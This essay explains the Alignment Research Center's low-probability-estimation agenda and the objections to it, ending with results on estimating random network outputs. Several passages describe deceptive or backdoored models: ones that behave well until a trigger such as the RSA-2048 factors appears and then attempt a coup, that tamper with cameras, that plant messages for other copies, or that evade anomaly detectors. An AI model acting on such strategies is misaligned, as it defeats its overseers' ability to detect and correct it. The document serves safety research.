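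Research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make an otherwise normal model misbehave, supports the same conclusion. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the model's behaviour will find, and that for some kinds of model even an observer with all the weights can't detect them. ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies a formal notion of backdoors. The problem resembles deceptive alignment, since in both cases a model behaves well until it meets a particular cue, but a person chose the backdoor's cue, while a deceptively aligned system acquired its aims in training.

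These arguments rule out a method that works on every possible set of weights. They don't show that ordinary training scrambles a network's structure, and researchers have found some recognisable structure in trained networks. But training against an estimate can favour models whose misbehaviour the estimator misses, and some of these might have well-hidden structure.

Watching the training process is meant to avoid the problem, because structure can be easy to record as it forms but infeasible to recover later. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Anyone who saw the multiplication can write the primes down. Similarly, if a training algorithm produced a readable network and then scrambled it, an explaining algorithm that watched could keep the readable version and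 pass it to the estimator.

For a real network, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines adding each thing the model learns to the explanation as the model learns it. For a model that plays Go, one such item might be a rule of thumb about which moves to consider when the board looks a certain way. ARC thinks that extracting every such item from the finished model would be completely infeasible, but that all of them can likely be extracted during training. It accepts the comparison with training a second, honest model as "very loosely correct".

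Watching training would not help the explaining algorithm with structure that was already scrambled when it entered the network. If somebody hid a scrambled program in the training data and the network learned to run it, the algorithm would have access only to the scrambled version.

The plan also requires the developer to give the explaining algorithm the starting weights, the data and every update, and to run it from the start of training. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, points out that language models spend much of their training learning to predict the next word, before anyone trains them to act as assistants. The explanation would have to start by accounting for why the model predicts text well, and be general enough to convert later into an explanation of why the model rarely causes a catastrophe. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds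 this daunting.

He also asks what would happen if ARC took a finished method to a company that was only refining a base model from years earlier. He believes ARC thinks this could make the plan unworkable, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. The extra cost would then include a second full training run as well as the explanation.

### Explanations that have to be taken on trust

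The matching sampling principle lets π include statements that G can't check, and an explaining algorithm may have good grounds for including them. The Alignment Research Center imagines a training algorithm that tries random settings of the weights until it finds one whose average output happens to be much higher than its structure would suggest. The explaining algorithm has access to the search, so it can report the high average without a short proof of it.

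ARC's rule is that π should leave out accidents that arose by chance but include those that training selected for. Two networks with identical weights could therefore need different explanations. π would include an accident in the weights if they came from a long search for unlucky weights, but not if they came from a single random draw. This fits the aim of being competitive with the training process, since the information π adds is about how training selected the weights.

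The alternative is to give G enough time to do without the unproved statement. The earlier example used the most extreme of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random functions, whose average is about 37 standard deviations from one half. If the functions have 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, that average could be about 0.518. Suppose π contains only the statement that the function looks random. If G checks 350,000 inputs and assumes the rest split evenly, its estimate is off by about 0.012. That is about 14 times the typical error of sampling with the same number of runs, which is about 0.0008.

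Searching all the settings of θ can raise G's squared error roughly in proportion to the length of θ. ARC compensates by multiplying G's time limit by that length. In the example, G could then check 350,000 inputs, while sampling would have only 350 runs and a typical error of about 0.027, so G would be more accurate. But for a network with a billion weights, this would raise a limit of a million runs to at least 10¹⁵, which is more than ARC expects anyone to be able to run.

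Real training can't search every setting of the weights. If it tried only a million random candidates, the most extreme would have an average about five standard deviations from one half, and four times as many runs would be enough for G to match sampling. Gradient descent doesn't pick candidates at random, so this calculation doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that the number of extra runs needed to do without trust depends on how extensively training searched, and that the length of the weights sets only an upper limit.

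ARC prefers to accept explanations that nobody can check. A developer would therefore have to trust the algorithm that finds the explanation and the training record it reads, which could be a problem if the system in training found a way to influence either.

### Compression as a form of explanation

ARC's current best guess is that explanations should be certain kinds of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very low complexity, while the results of a million fair coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself.

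Any rare property of a network's weights lowers their Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the weights θ are 1,000 bits long and have a strange property that only one in a billion settings has. About 2⁹⁷⁰ settings have it, so a program can identify θ by its position in a list of them. This takes 970 bits plus a description of the property, instead of 1,000 bits. But the program might have to test up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings to rebuild θ, so a useful explanation has to be quick to unpack as well as short.

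Complexity also doesn't separate structure from noise. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the shortest program that prints the string of results from a million flips has about 469,000 bits, nearly all of which record which flips came up tails. Sophistication leaves out such detail. Informally, it is the length of the shortest program that describes a set small enough that the string looks like a random member of it. For the coin, this program is very short, because "flips of a coin with a 90% chance of heads" describes everything except the noise.

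The set serves the same purpose as the reference class in the earlier estimates for logical formulas. If an explanation identified a set in which the trained weights were typical, an estimator that worked for typical members of that set could handle the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. Neither complexity nor sophistication is computable in general, so ARC is interested in versions limited to programs that finish within a set time.

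One proposal from the Alignment Research Center starts with an estimator that needs no explanation but works only for programs that have no efficient compression, meaning no significantly shorter program can rebuild them in time proportional to their length. When a program does have an efficient compression, that compression is supplied as the explanation π. G checks that π rebuilds the original program, then applies that estimator to π.

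The network that computes h(x) twice shows why this might work. Its weights contain the same function in two places, so a shorter program could store the function once and use it twice. An estimator given the shorter program should be more likely to detect that the two results must agree.

G can verify a compression, unlike a statement that the weights are unlucky. But compression alone would miss the unlucky function, because its weights look random and the only evident way to shorten them is to repeat the search that found them, which is far too slow to count as efficient. ARC also says it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find the compression during training.

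AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, used no human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. Together they make a very short program, but running it means repeating the whole training run. The Alignment Research Center suggests that the right explanation might be a series of programs starting with that one, each longer than the one before and quicker to run. Weights saved halfway through training would not be a useful member of the series, because they take up as much space as the finished weights. The intermediate programs would have to capture what the network had learned in less space.

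The idea also suggests a link between watching a network's training and writing short programs that would recreate the network, though ARC says it doesn't fully understand the connection. Its 2026 overview calls many of the thoughts in this part of the agenda "half-baked", which it attributes to ARC not fully understanding even one non-trivial problem. The closest published attempt is a partial solution for a two-layer network in which training changes only the second layer. The overview says good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

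### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi's main objection is that an explaining algorithm might spend its time on the wrong things. ARC has recommended his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans. When he left ARC, the plan was to score explanations by how well they covered what mattered, and to let the algorithm improve the score until its compute ran out. Some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, for reasons that lie in American history. The algorithm should take such a fact as given. But if it also took as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it would miss the deception that the method is meant to find.

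Other facts have explanations that the model has never found. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A score that rewarded deeper explanations would push the algorithm to rediscover Newton's theory. The existence proof does not apply here, because that information was never part of training. The search could take arbitrarily longer than training and still find nothing related to deception. Limiting the search to what the model knows would avoid this, but Matolcsi doubts that "what the model knows" is clear enough to build into a score. Another option was to work backwards from the catastrophe detector to the parts of the model that affect it, but he says that ARC had no actual plan for doing this.

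He also doubts that explanations are always about as short as the facts they explain. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which is that square grids of +1s and −1s with a certain balanced pattern exist in every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation everyone has missed.

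One reply to the post compared the search for explanations to training. Through gradient descent, a model already comes to memorise some facts and derive others from them, without anyone specifying how. A well-designed score might produce the same division, and deception would then never be treated as a basic fact, because a deceptive model acts on reasons. Matolcsi answered that training divides facts well because doing so improves the model's performance. Explaining a hidden plan may not improve anything that training measures, yet the score would have to reward it while ignoring countless other facts that don't affect performance.

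In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC posted a longer reply, which abandons the idea of choosing what to explain. ARC now wants to explain everything in a system whose inputs are formally defined. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation π would also have roughly a trillion parameters and would cover all the structure the network had learned. An estimator should be able to use it to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question, one that takes n bits to pick out, might need about n more bits of explanation. π leaves out unstructured detail, and the estimator handles more of that detail as its compute budget grows.

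This answers the objection about priorities but makes the task harder. The algorithm now has to account for all the learned structure in a time comparable to training, whereas it could have skipped most of the network if it had to explain only what bore on catastrophes. The reply acknowledges that the change makes the agenda look a lot more ambitious, and that a choice remains about which facts to model when inputs come from the real world, where the problem of the apples and the Moon would come up again. Matolcsi thanked the reply's author and said that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

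Matolcsi puts the chance of the full plan succeeding at about 0%, and reports that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He adds that the bet is now specific enough that, if it is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

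## Can the estimator know what the system knows about its inputs and actions?

Even a perfect explanation of a model's weights would not reveal which inputs the model will receive. The catastrophe probability depends on the input distribution D as well as on the model, and the developer has to supply D. If the model can predict what it will encounter after release better than the developer can, an estimate can be exactly right for D and still be a poor guide to what the model will do in use.

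### Inputs that testers can't produce

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a deceptively aligned system that expects to receive a particular input that will give it a good opportunity to cause harm. The testers may not know about this input, or may know what it would look like but be unable to make it. ARC's examples include a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects somebody to solve eventually, and a prediction about the future based on "arcane sociological principles".

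Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) describes a concrete version of the puzzle, which he credits to Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until a prompt contains the two primes, and then carry out a coup. It can check them with one multiplication, so it would almost never mistake a test for a real opportunity. Eventually somebody will have enough computing power to factor the number, and the model will act when it sees the primes.

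If the developer tried to cover this case by having D insert random primes of the right size, the estimate would barely change. There are about 10³⁰⁵ primes with 1,024 bits, so the chance that a random one is a factor of RSA-2048 is about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Even an ideal estimator would add only this amount to the catastrophe probability, which is negligible compared with the 10⁻³⁰ probability that the benign assistant in the earlier example caused a catastrophe by accident. But on a prompt with the right primes, the probability of catastrophe would be 1.

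Training against the estimate fails for the same reason. If accidents contribute 10⁻³⁰ to the estimate, removing the hidden trigger lowers it by about one part in 10²⁷⁵, a signal that Matolcsi says would be "lost in the noise". An ARC researcher who replied to an earlier post in his series listed this problem among the objections that seemed most serious. Matolcsi says ARC believes it will need a more sophisticated kind of estimate for such cases, but he knows of no proposal for one.

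### Widening the distribution

The simplest remedy the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests is to add random noise to the training inputs, so that D covers more possibilities. With enough noise, D becomes uniform over all inputs and includes every catastrophic one, but the ones that matter could still be far too rare. If a prompt consists of 1,000 characters chosen at random from 100 symbols, the chance that it contains a given 50-character phrase is about 10⁻⁹⁷. Any catastrophic inputs more common than this would probably be gibberish that happened to confuse the model. ARC thinks making a model safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in practice.

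A red team can produce more realistic inputs, for instance by having another AI system modify the training inputs. If D describes the team's method, a good estimator could return the method's chance of finding a catastrophic input even when the team never finds one. This doesn't help with an input that the method has practically no chance of producing, such as a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048.

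A mechanistic estimator doesn't have to draw inputs from D, so a developer could use a D that nobody can sample, provided the developer can describe it. For example, D could consist of all prompts that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048. Nobody can write one of these prompts today, but anyone could check whether a given prompt is in D. An estimator with a good explanation of the model could deduce that the model multiplies the two numbers, that their product equals RSA-2048 on every input in D, and that the model then acts. It would return a probability near 1 without access to the factors. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano similarly wants a training objective that reflects what a model would do in situations nobody can sample in the lab.

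The estimator needs an explanation that links the condition to the catastrophe. If it treated the two as unrelated, it would return 10⁻³⁰ again. Someone also has to think of the condition. A developer who suspects RSA-2048 can define this D, but the model could have used any of countless other puzzles. And some conditions are hard to define. Hilton's imaginary model waits for convincing evidence that the year is 2032, and nobody has a formal definition of such evidence.

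A developer could instead search for the D that gives the highest estimate. One proposal starts with a language model prompted to write cases in which M misbehaves, then adjusts the language model to raise the estimated catastrophe probability. Matolcsi doubts this would work. He thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and even harder to predict that a system might misbehave on that distribution when nobody can point to a single input that would make it misbehave.

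The search also needs some sign that it is getting closer. In the RSA example, every D made up of wrong primes gives the same estimate, so searching through the primes would amount to factoring the number. Searching through possible conditions might work better if the explanation showed which condition the model checks. Matolcsi is more hopeful about training against distributions with radically simpler tools than those ARC has in mind, and thinks this could be fairly useful.

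### Learning the distribution from examples

Ordinary requests are easy to collect, but their distribution has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center says that the distribution it most cares about resembles "plausible inputs for GPT-6", which a developer knows only through examples. Nobody can deduce from a model's structure how many people will ask for homework help and how many for relationship advice, so someone has to count the requests.

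ARC's simplest case shows how an estimator could use examples without running the model on them. Each input x is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with a known variance σ² and an unknown mean μ. We have T examples and want the average of f(x), where f is the function that the model computes. Sampling would run f on every example and average the results. The alternative has two steps:

1. Use the average of the examples as an estimate of μ.
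2. Calculate mechanistically the average of f over a Gaussian with that mean and variance σ².

Sampling has an expected squared error of Var(f(x))/T. In the two-step method, the only error comes from the estimate of μ, which has an expected squared error of σ²/T. ARC notes that both methods therefore improve in proportion to 1/T, but that the two-step method has a better constant. A standard identity for Gaussians shows how much better. When T is large,

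(squared error of the two-step method) / (squared error of sampling) ≈ ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x). Since ρ² is never above 1, the two-step method is at least as accurate. It gains nothing if f is a straight line, because ρ² is then exactly 1.

The gain can be very large for rare events. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and f returns 1 only when x is above 4, which happens about 32 times in a million. With 10,000 examples, sampling has a 73% chance of including no such input, and its typical error is about 180% of the true value, compared with about 4% for the two-step method. If the threshold is 6, the event happens about once in a billion. Sampling then almost always returns 0, while the two-step method is still typically within about 6% of the true value.

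This accuracy depends on the inputs following a Gaussian. Suppose that one input in 100,000 comes from some other source, and that half of the inputs from that source are above 6. The true probability is then about 5 in a million, roughly 5,000 times the estimate. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 examples include nothing from the other source, so the data would probably not reveal the problem. A mechanistic calculation can be exact about the model and still be wrong by this much because the description of the inputs is wrong.

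The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that an estimator probably needs some prior assumption about the form of D. It suggests richer forms, such as the output of a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into realistic data. Someone would have to train that network on real examples, and the estimate would depend on how well it had learned the rare ones. ARC says it has spent very little time on these problems, although it now sees them as well-defined technical questions.

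In Matolcsi's example, a model acts catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, a prompt has all three with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But if a tenth of the prompts with the first property also have the second, and a tenth of those with both have the third, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 250,000 times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts could easily miss this correlation.

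Matolcsi points out that this correlation is a fact about the people who write prompts, and that the model's weights may contain no information about it. He reports ARC's position that an estimate needs to reflect the correlation only if the model has learned it. He finds this reasonable for a model that plans its misbehaviour. But he expects that a model's weights usually contain no information about how often a prompt will accidentally trigger a malfunction, so an estimate limited to the information in the weights would be of little use against ordinary malfunctions.

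In 2026, ARC's longer reply to his first post proposed using machine learning to learn facts about the inputs, then explaining the model's behaviour mechanistically given those facts. If the learned facts cover everything about the environment that helps to predict the model's training loss, they should cover everything the model could have learned about that environment. The method would favour simple facts, so that it couldn't record "this model always behaves well" as a fact about the data, since that statement is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano concedes in *Returning to ARC* that the learned descriptions of the world must themselves generalise well to new situations.

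### When someone else chooses the inputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) forbids an estimator to generalise from samples of a model's behaviour, but allows it to generalise from samples of the world. Its reason is that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and may have optimised them to fool people, while nothing has optimised nature in this way. A footnote makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples in the data.

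The argument works well for homework questions, since students don't choose their questions to mislead an estimator, but it is much weaker for attackers. Someone who has found a prompt that breaks a system has a strong reason to keep it out of the logs until it is useful. A million past requests might contain no sign of the prompt, and the attacker could then send it thousands of times in a day. Attackers may also search with more resources than the red team had. The Alignment Research Center notes that people often get around AI systems' safeguards soon after release.

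Other AI systems may also write the model's inputs. Training has optimised those systems too, so their past messages are no better evidence than the model's own behaviour in tests. A model working on a long task also helps choose its own later inputs through the notes it saves and the pages it opens. If a deceptively aligned model left a message that would trigger misbehaviour in another copy of itself, the estimator could not detect the danger from any sample of earlier inputs.

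A developer with the weights of all the systems involved could treat them as one large model and analyse it mechanistically. This would preserve ARC's rule but make the calculation much bigger, and it would not work for human attackers or another company's systems. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked whether the agenda extends to many agents interacting over long periods, as in July's attack on Hugging Face.

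### Harms that the detector can't recognise

A model M may also understand its actions better than the catastrophe detector C does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would start by building C from a weaker AI system that the developer trusts. This system would get more time than M to compensate for its weakness. It could question M about each part of a suggested action, run experiments to check the answers, and flag anything it didn't understand. ARC says it doesn't yet know how to build a good enough C.

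As the example of the two assistants showed, an estimate can still be useful if C recognises only a small fraction of harmful plans, but not if M can pick plans that C has no chance of recognising. Even if C recognises 99.9% of harmful plans, M may be able to tell which ones are in the remaining 0.1% and choose only from those, and then C will never return 1. So the safety argument holds only if C has some chance of recognising each harmful plan that M could deliberately choose.

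ARC's 2026 overview suggests that information from the training run could help with harms that people don't understand. Suppose M has learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. An explaining algorithm that tracked M's training would have given the estimator this information. But the estimator predicts what C will return. If C evaluates the design without information about the chemistry, it returns 0, and a perfectly informed estimator will correctly predict 0. The fact about ozone raises the estimate only if C evaluates the consequences, for example by using a measurement of the ozone layer 20 years later. The estimator would then have to predict how M's actions affect the world.

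Christiano proposes one such question in *Returning to ARC*: what is the chance that something would look "horribly wrong" if a person investigated this incident? He expects the estimated probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, whether or not anyone investigates. The question fails if the model takes over in a way that an investigator wouldn't notice. One could instead ask about a large investigation, carried out with every AI system shut down and at the moment when its findings would be most damning. Christiano thinks reliable answers to such questions would be a huge advance, though still "far from bulletproof".

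### Looking good for the wrong reason

This question is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer for themselves. The standard example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond and is trained to take actions after which the cameras still show the diamond. If somebody steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras, the SmartVault may know the diamond is gone while the people watching the screens do not. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the same risk for any system that picks actions by their predicted results, since such a system may pick actions that only look good.

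In 2024, the Alignment Research Center suggested that low probability estimation could help. Even a skilled robber, or the system itself, might get caught tampering once in a trillion attempts. A developer could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the SmartVault to lower it, without needing examples of sophisticated tampering. But if the robber's method is undetectable, there is again no detectable tampering to estimate.

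As a repair, the Alignment Research Center proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks why an outcome looks good. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines two steps. The first is to find the normal reason the cameras show the diamond, using training examples without tampering. The second is to test whether that reason still applies on each new input. In training the cameras show the diamond because it is there, so tampering should count as an anomaly even if the pictures are perfect. The post calls this outline a "vague hope". For the engineering assistant, the method would have to distinguish a plan that looks harmless because it is from one that M designed to look harmless.

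This kind of check would also help with the factors of RSA-2048, because it runs on the actual input when it arrives, so nobody has to foresee the input or include it in D. But the developer needs a safe way to respond when the check raises an alarm, and ARC notes that blocking the output could be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback.

It is also unclear what should count as an anomaly. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a hypothetical robber who sends a swarm of nanobots after the diamond, and a SmartVault that honestly defeats them with nanobots of its own. Nothing like this happened in training, so the method might raise a false alarm. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar drill could trigger one, while his former colleagues expected this only in more outlandish cases. The method could also miss a real betrayal. A scheming system behaves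 well in training and attacks later for the same reason, to gain power, so its attack might not count as an anomaly.

ARC considered detecting tampering through the contradictory evidence it leaves when half finished. Suppose we delete half of the SmartVault's actions. If it was really guarding the diamond, the robber may now succeed, but all the cameras will show the same thing. If it was tampering with the cameras, one may show the diamond while another shows an empty case. A developer could therefore look for a subset of actions that leads to a contradiction.

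Matolcsi likes the idea but describes several gaps. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, although an efficient search might avoid trying them all. If the SmartVault hires people to do the tampering, deleting some of its own actions may not produce a contradiction. And if the robber attacks the cameras, an honest SmartVault has to defend them all. Deleting half of its actions would then leave some cameras undefended and produce contradictory pictures, so the honest system would appear to have tampered with them. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged this last problem and had no solution.

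ARC also studied an easier case called safe distillation, in which a slow, trusted model T defines the right answer and a fast, untrusted model U has to give the same answer. An anomaly is then a disagreement between them, and the task is to detect one when there isn't time to run T. Matolcsi doubts that T would help much. In his example, T plays chess by searching every possible continuation, and U is a neural network that usually picks the same moves. He can't imagine how anyone would match U's activations to steps of T's search to detect a deliberately bad move.

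By 2026 the idea was still informal. The Alignment Research Center's overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says that nobody has turned it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. Its author can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Work on it is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well. Christiano says that his thoughts on a harder task, defining "the diamond is there" as whatever normally causes the pictures, are "far from a complete story".

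### What the system knows

When testers can't name or produce an input, ARC falls back on the standard of being competitive with the AI system. Matolcsi says that even after working at ARC he can't explain what this standard means in practice.

He tests it by imagining that we give ChatGPT a prompt of ten words picked at random from an English dictionary. What is the probability that it writes at least 100 words, ending with "I want to kill you"? He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because so many unlikely routes lead to that ending. If ChatGPT can also search the web as it writes, the probability depends on what it finds. He says ARC usually responds that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, a standard that might not be high.

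Matolcsi sees two ways to understand "what the model knows". It could mean the expectations that training has built into the weights, which the model may be unable to report. He can't say what those would imply about the 100-word response. Or it could mean a probability that a scheming model uses when it plans, such as its estimate of when somebody will factor RSA-2048. Extracting that probability would be very useful, but he thinks it is no different from getting the model to reveal the colour of a ball that it would rather lie about. Low probability estimation would then depend on a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, one of the problems it was meant to help solve. He also doubts that following distributions through the network would help, because the number exists only when the model makes its plan.

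The matching sampling principle doesn't require a definition of what the model knows, but it takes D as given, and a scheming model's expectations matter most when they are about inputs that D leaves out.

For those inputs, ARC would rely on the explanation built during training, which could capture a belief that someone will eventually factor RSA-2048. The explanation would not directly capture a conclusion the model reached after release, for example from a news report about a new factoring method. To account for that, the estimator would have to predict that the model might read such a report and what it would conclude.

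## Where do estimators already beat sampling?

Random networks are the natural place to start testing the matching sampling principle because no training process has selected their weights. An explanation π would therefore add nothing, and a good estimator should match sampling without it. This lets researchers test the estimator by itself, averaging its error over many random draws of the weights.

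Random networks are also the first step in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. Training begins with random weights, so an estimate that is updated throughout training has to be good before the first training step. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a bet that researchers can first find good estimators for random networks, then adapt them with each step of training. Success on random networks supports the first half of this bet, but it gives no evidence that anyone can find explanations for trained networks.

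The main result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which Wu, Lecomte, Winer, Robinson, Hilton and Christiano published in May 2026. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. With L hidden layers of n neurons each, it computes

M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾x) …),

where each W is an n × n matrix of weights and φ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. Each weight comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the input x is a list of n independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

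The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs. The average over all networks is 0, because the final weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. To do better than guessing 0, an estimator has to use the particular network's weights.

### Cumulant propagation

The estimator, called cumulant propagation, passes a description of the activations from layer to layer and never runs the network on an input. The description consists of cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means and second-order cumulants are covariances, including each neuron's variance. Higher orders record relations that the lower orders miss. For three activations X, Y and Z,

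E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y,Z) + κ(Y)κ(X,Z) + κ(Z)κ(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z),

where E means "average of" and κ denotes a cumulant. There is one term for each way of splitting the three activations into groups. Dropping the last term amounts to presuming that the three have no joint relation beyond their means and covariances, which is a form of the presumption of independence.

A Gaussian's cumulants above the second order are all zero, so a distribution's higher cumulants measure how far it is from Gaussian. For example, a ReLU turns a standard Gaussian into a lopsided distribution with a third cumulant of about 0.33.

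In a wide random network, each neuron adds up n activations with small random weights, and a sum of many weakly related terms is close to Gaussian. Third-order cumulants of these sums are typically about 1/n in size, and most fourth-order ones are smaller still. A few orders of cumulants are therefore enough, so the estimator tracks them up to a maximum order, K, and ignores nearly all of the rest.

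Each layer involves two steps. The first, multiplying by the weight matrix W, is simple because it changes the cumulants by exact rules. If the old means are μ and the old covariance matrix is Σ, the new ones are Wμ and WΣWᵀ, and higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern with more copies of W.

The second step is the activation function, which the estimator replaces with a Hermite expansion. This is a sum of polynomials that fits the function best where the neuron's values are most common. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input z, the first three terms are

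ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

This gives 2.00 at z = 2 and 0.00 at z = −2, both correct to two decimal places, but it gives 0.20 instead of 0 at z = 0. Each neuron has its own expansion, matched to its mean and variance. A general formula then turns the cumulants of the inputs into those of the outputs, and the estimator keeps only the formula's largest terms.

Keeping only the largest terms works badly for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. Suppose that two neurons have Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c. After the ReLU, the covariance of their outputs is

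0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

At width 256, c is typically about 1/16 for two different neurons, so the second term is 2% of the first, and it shrinks further in wider networks. But for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, c is 1 at any width. The first term alone then gives 0.25, while the true variance of the output is 0.341.

To avoid this error, the estimator also expands powers of the activation function. The average of ReLU(z)² is 0.5, and subtracting the square of the mean, 0.159, gives the correct variance of 0.341. When K is odd, the estimator tracks one extra number, a sum of cumulants of order K + 1 in which the neurons appear in pairs. These cumulants are larger than others of that order, so dropping them would cause too much error.

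The simplest version, K = 1, tracks each neuron's mean and the average variance across the layer. In a wide network, each neuron in the first hidden layer receives an input with mean 0 and variance of about 2. After the ReLU, the neuron's output has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. In the second layer, a neuron's mean input is 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights, which is typically about 0.8 away from 0, and the variance is about 1.36. After the ReLU, the estimated mean is 0.97 for a neuron whose mean input was 0.8 and 0.17 for one whose mean input was −0.8. The estimator repeats these steps until it reaches the output, then returns the means.

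With one hidden layer, the result is exact because the inputs to that layer are Gaussian. Errors begin with the second hidden layer, whose inputs are only approximately Gaussian.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove two theorems about the time needed to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, each of which takes time of order n², for a total of n²/ε². The theorems state that:

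- the basic version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling;
- a factorised version takes time of order n/ε², which is n times faster, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n².

The factorised version gives the same answer as the basic one. It is faster because the n³ third-order cumulants of a random network can be rebuilt from about n² numbers, with a similar reduction at higher orders. There is no reduction for K = 1 or K = 2.

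The speeds follow from the choice of K, since tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ. Leaving out constants and the effect of depth, the costs are:

| K | Squared error | Basic version | Factorised version | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

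The basic version beats sampling by a factor of n in every row, but the theorem guarantees only that it matches sampling, because K has to be a whole number. If the target error is slightly below 1/n², K = 2 isn't accurate enough, and the estimator has to use K = 3, which takes n⁴ compute. Sampling can reach the same target with slightly more than n² runs, which also take about n⁴ compute in total. The factorised version would need only n³, so it would still beat sampling by a factor of n.

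Both theorems assume a fixed depth, a width that grows without limit, and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe the proofs could be extended to general activation functions with more effort. The error bound is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be much worse. And ε can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n, because K would then have to grow without limit. The theorems therefore don't cover estimating a narrow network's average to ever greater precision.

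Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, divided by the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. For K = 3, doubling the number of layers would then make the error 8 times larger, whereas the error of sampling doesn't increase with depth. The factorised version would also need about 4 times as much compute, because its compute grows with L², while a run of the network would need only twice as much. Together these changes would cut the advantage over sampling by a factor of about 16.

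### Tests against sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of K from 1 to 4. To find the true averages, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples, far more than any estimator's compute budget allowed. They repeated each test with five sets of random weights and measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

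At width 256, the factorised version's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same compute when the network had 2 hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller when it had 4. The conjecture about depth predicts roughly this drop in advantage. With 8 hidden layers, the factorised version became less accurate than sampling once K reached 4, but the theory implies that it would be more accurate again in a wide enough network.

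Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried to improve sampling with quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do. It reduced the error of simple sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so cumulant propagation kept most of its advantage in the shallower networks.

The error fell with width as predicted, in proportion to 1/nᴷ in wide networks. In narrow ones, a larger K sometimes made the estimate worse. Without the two corrections for repeated neurons, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method no longer matched sampling. Networks with two other common activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results to those with ReLUs.

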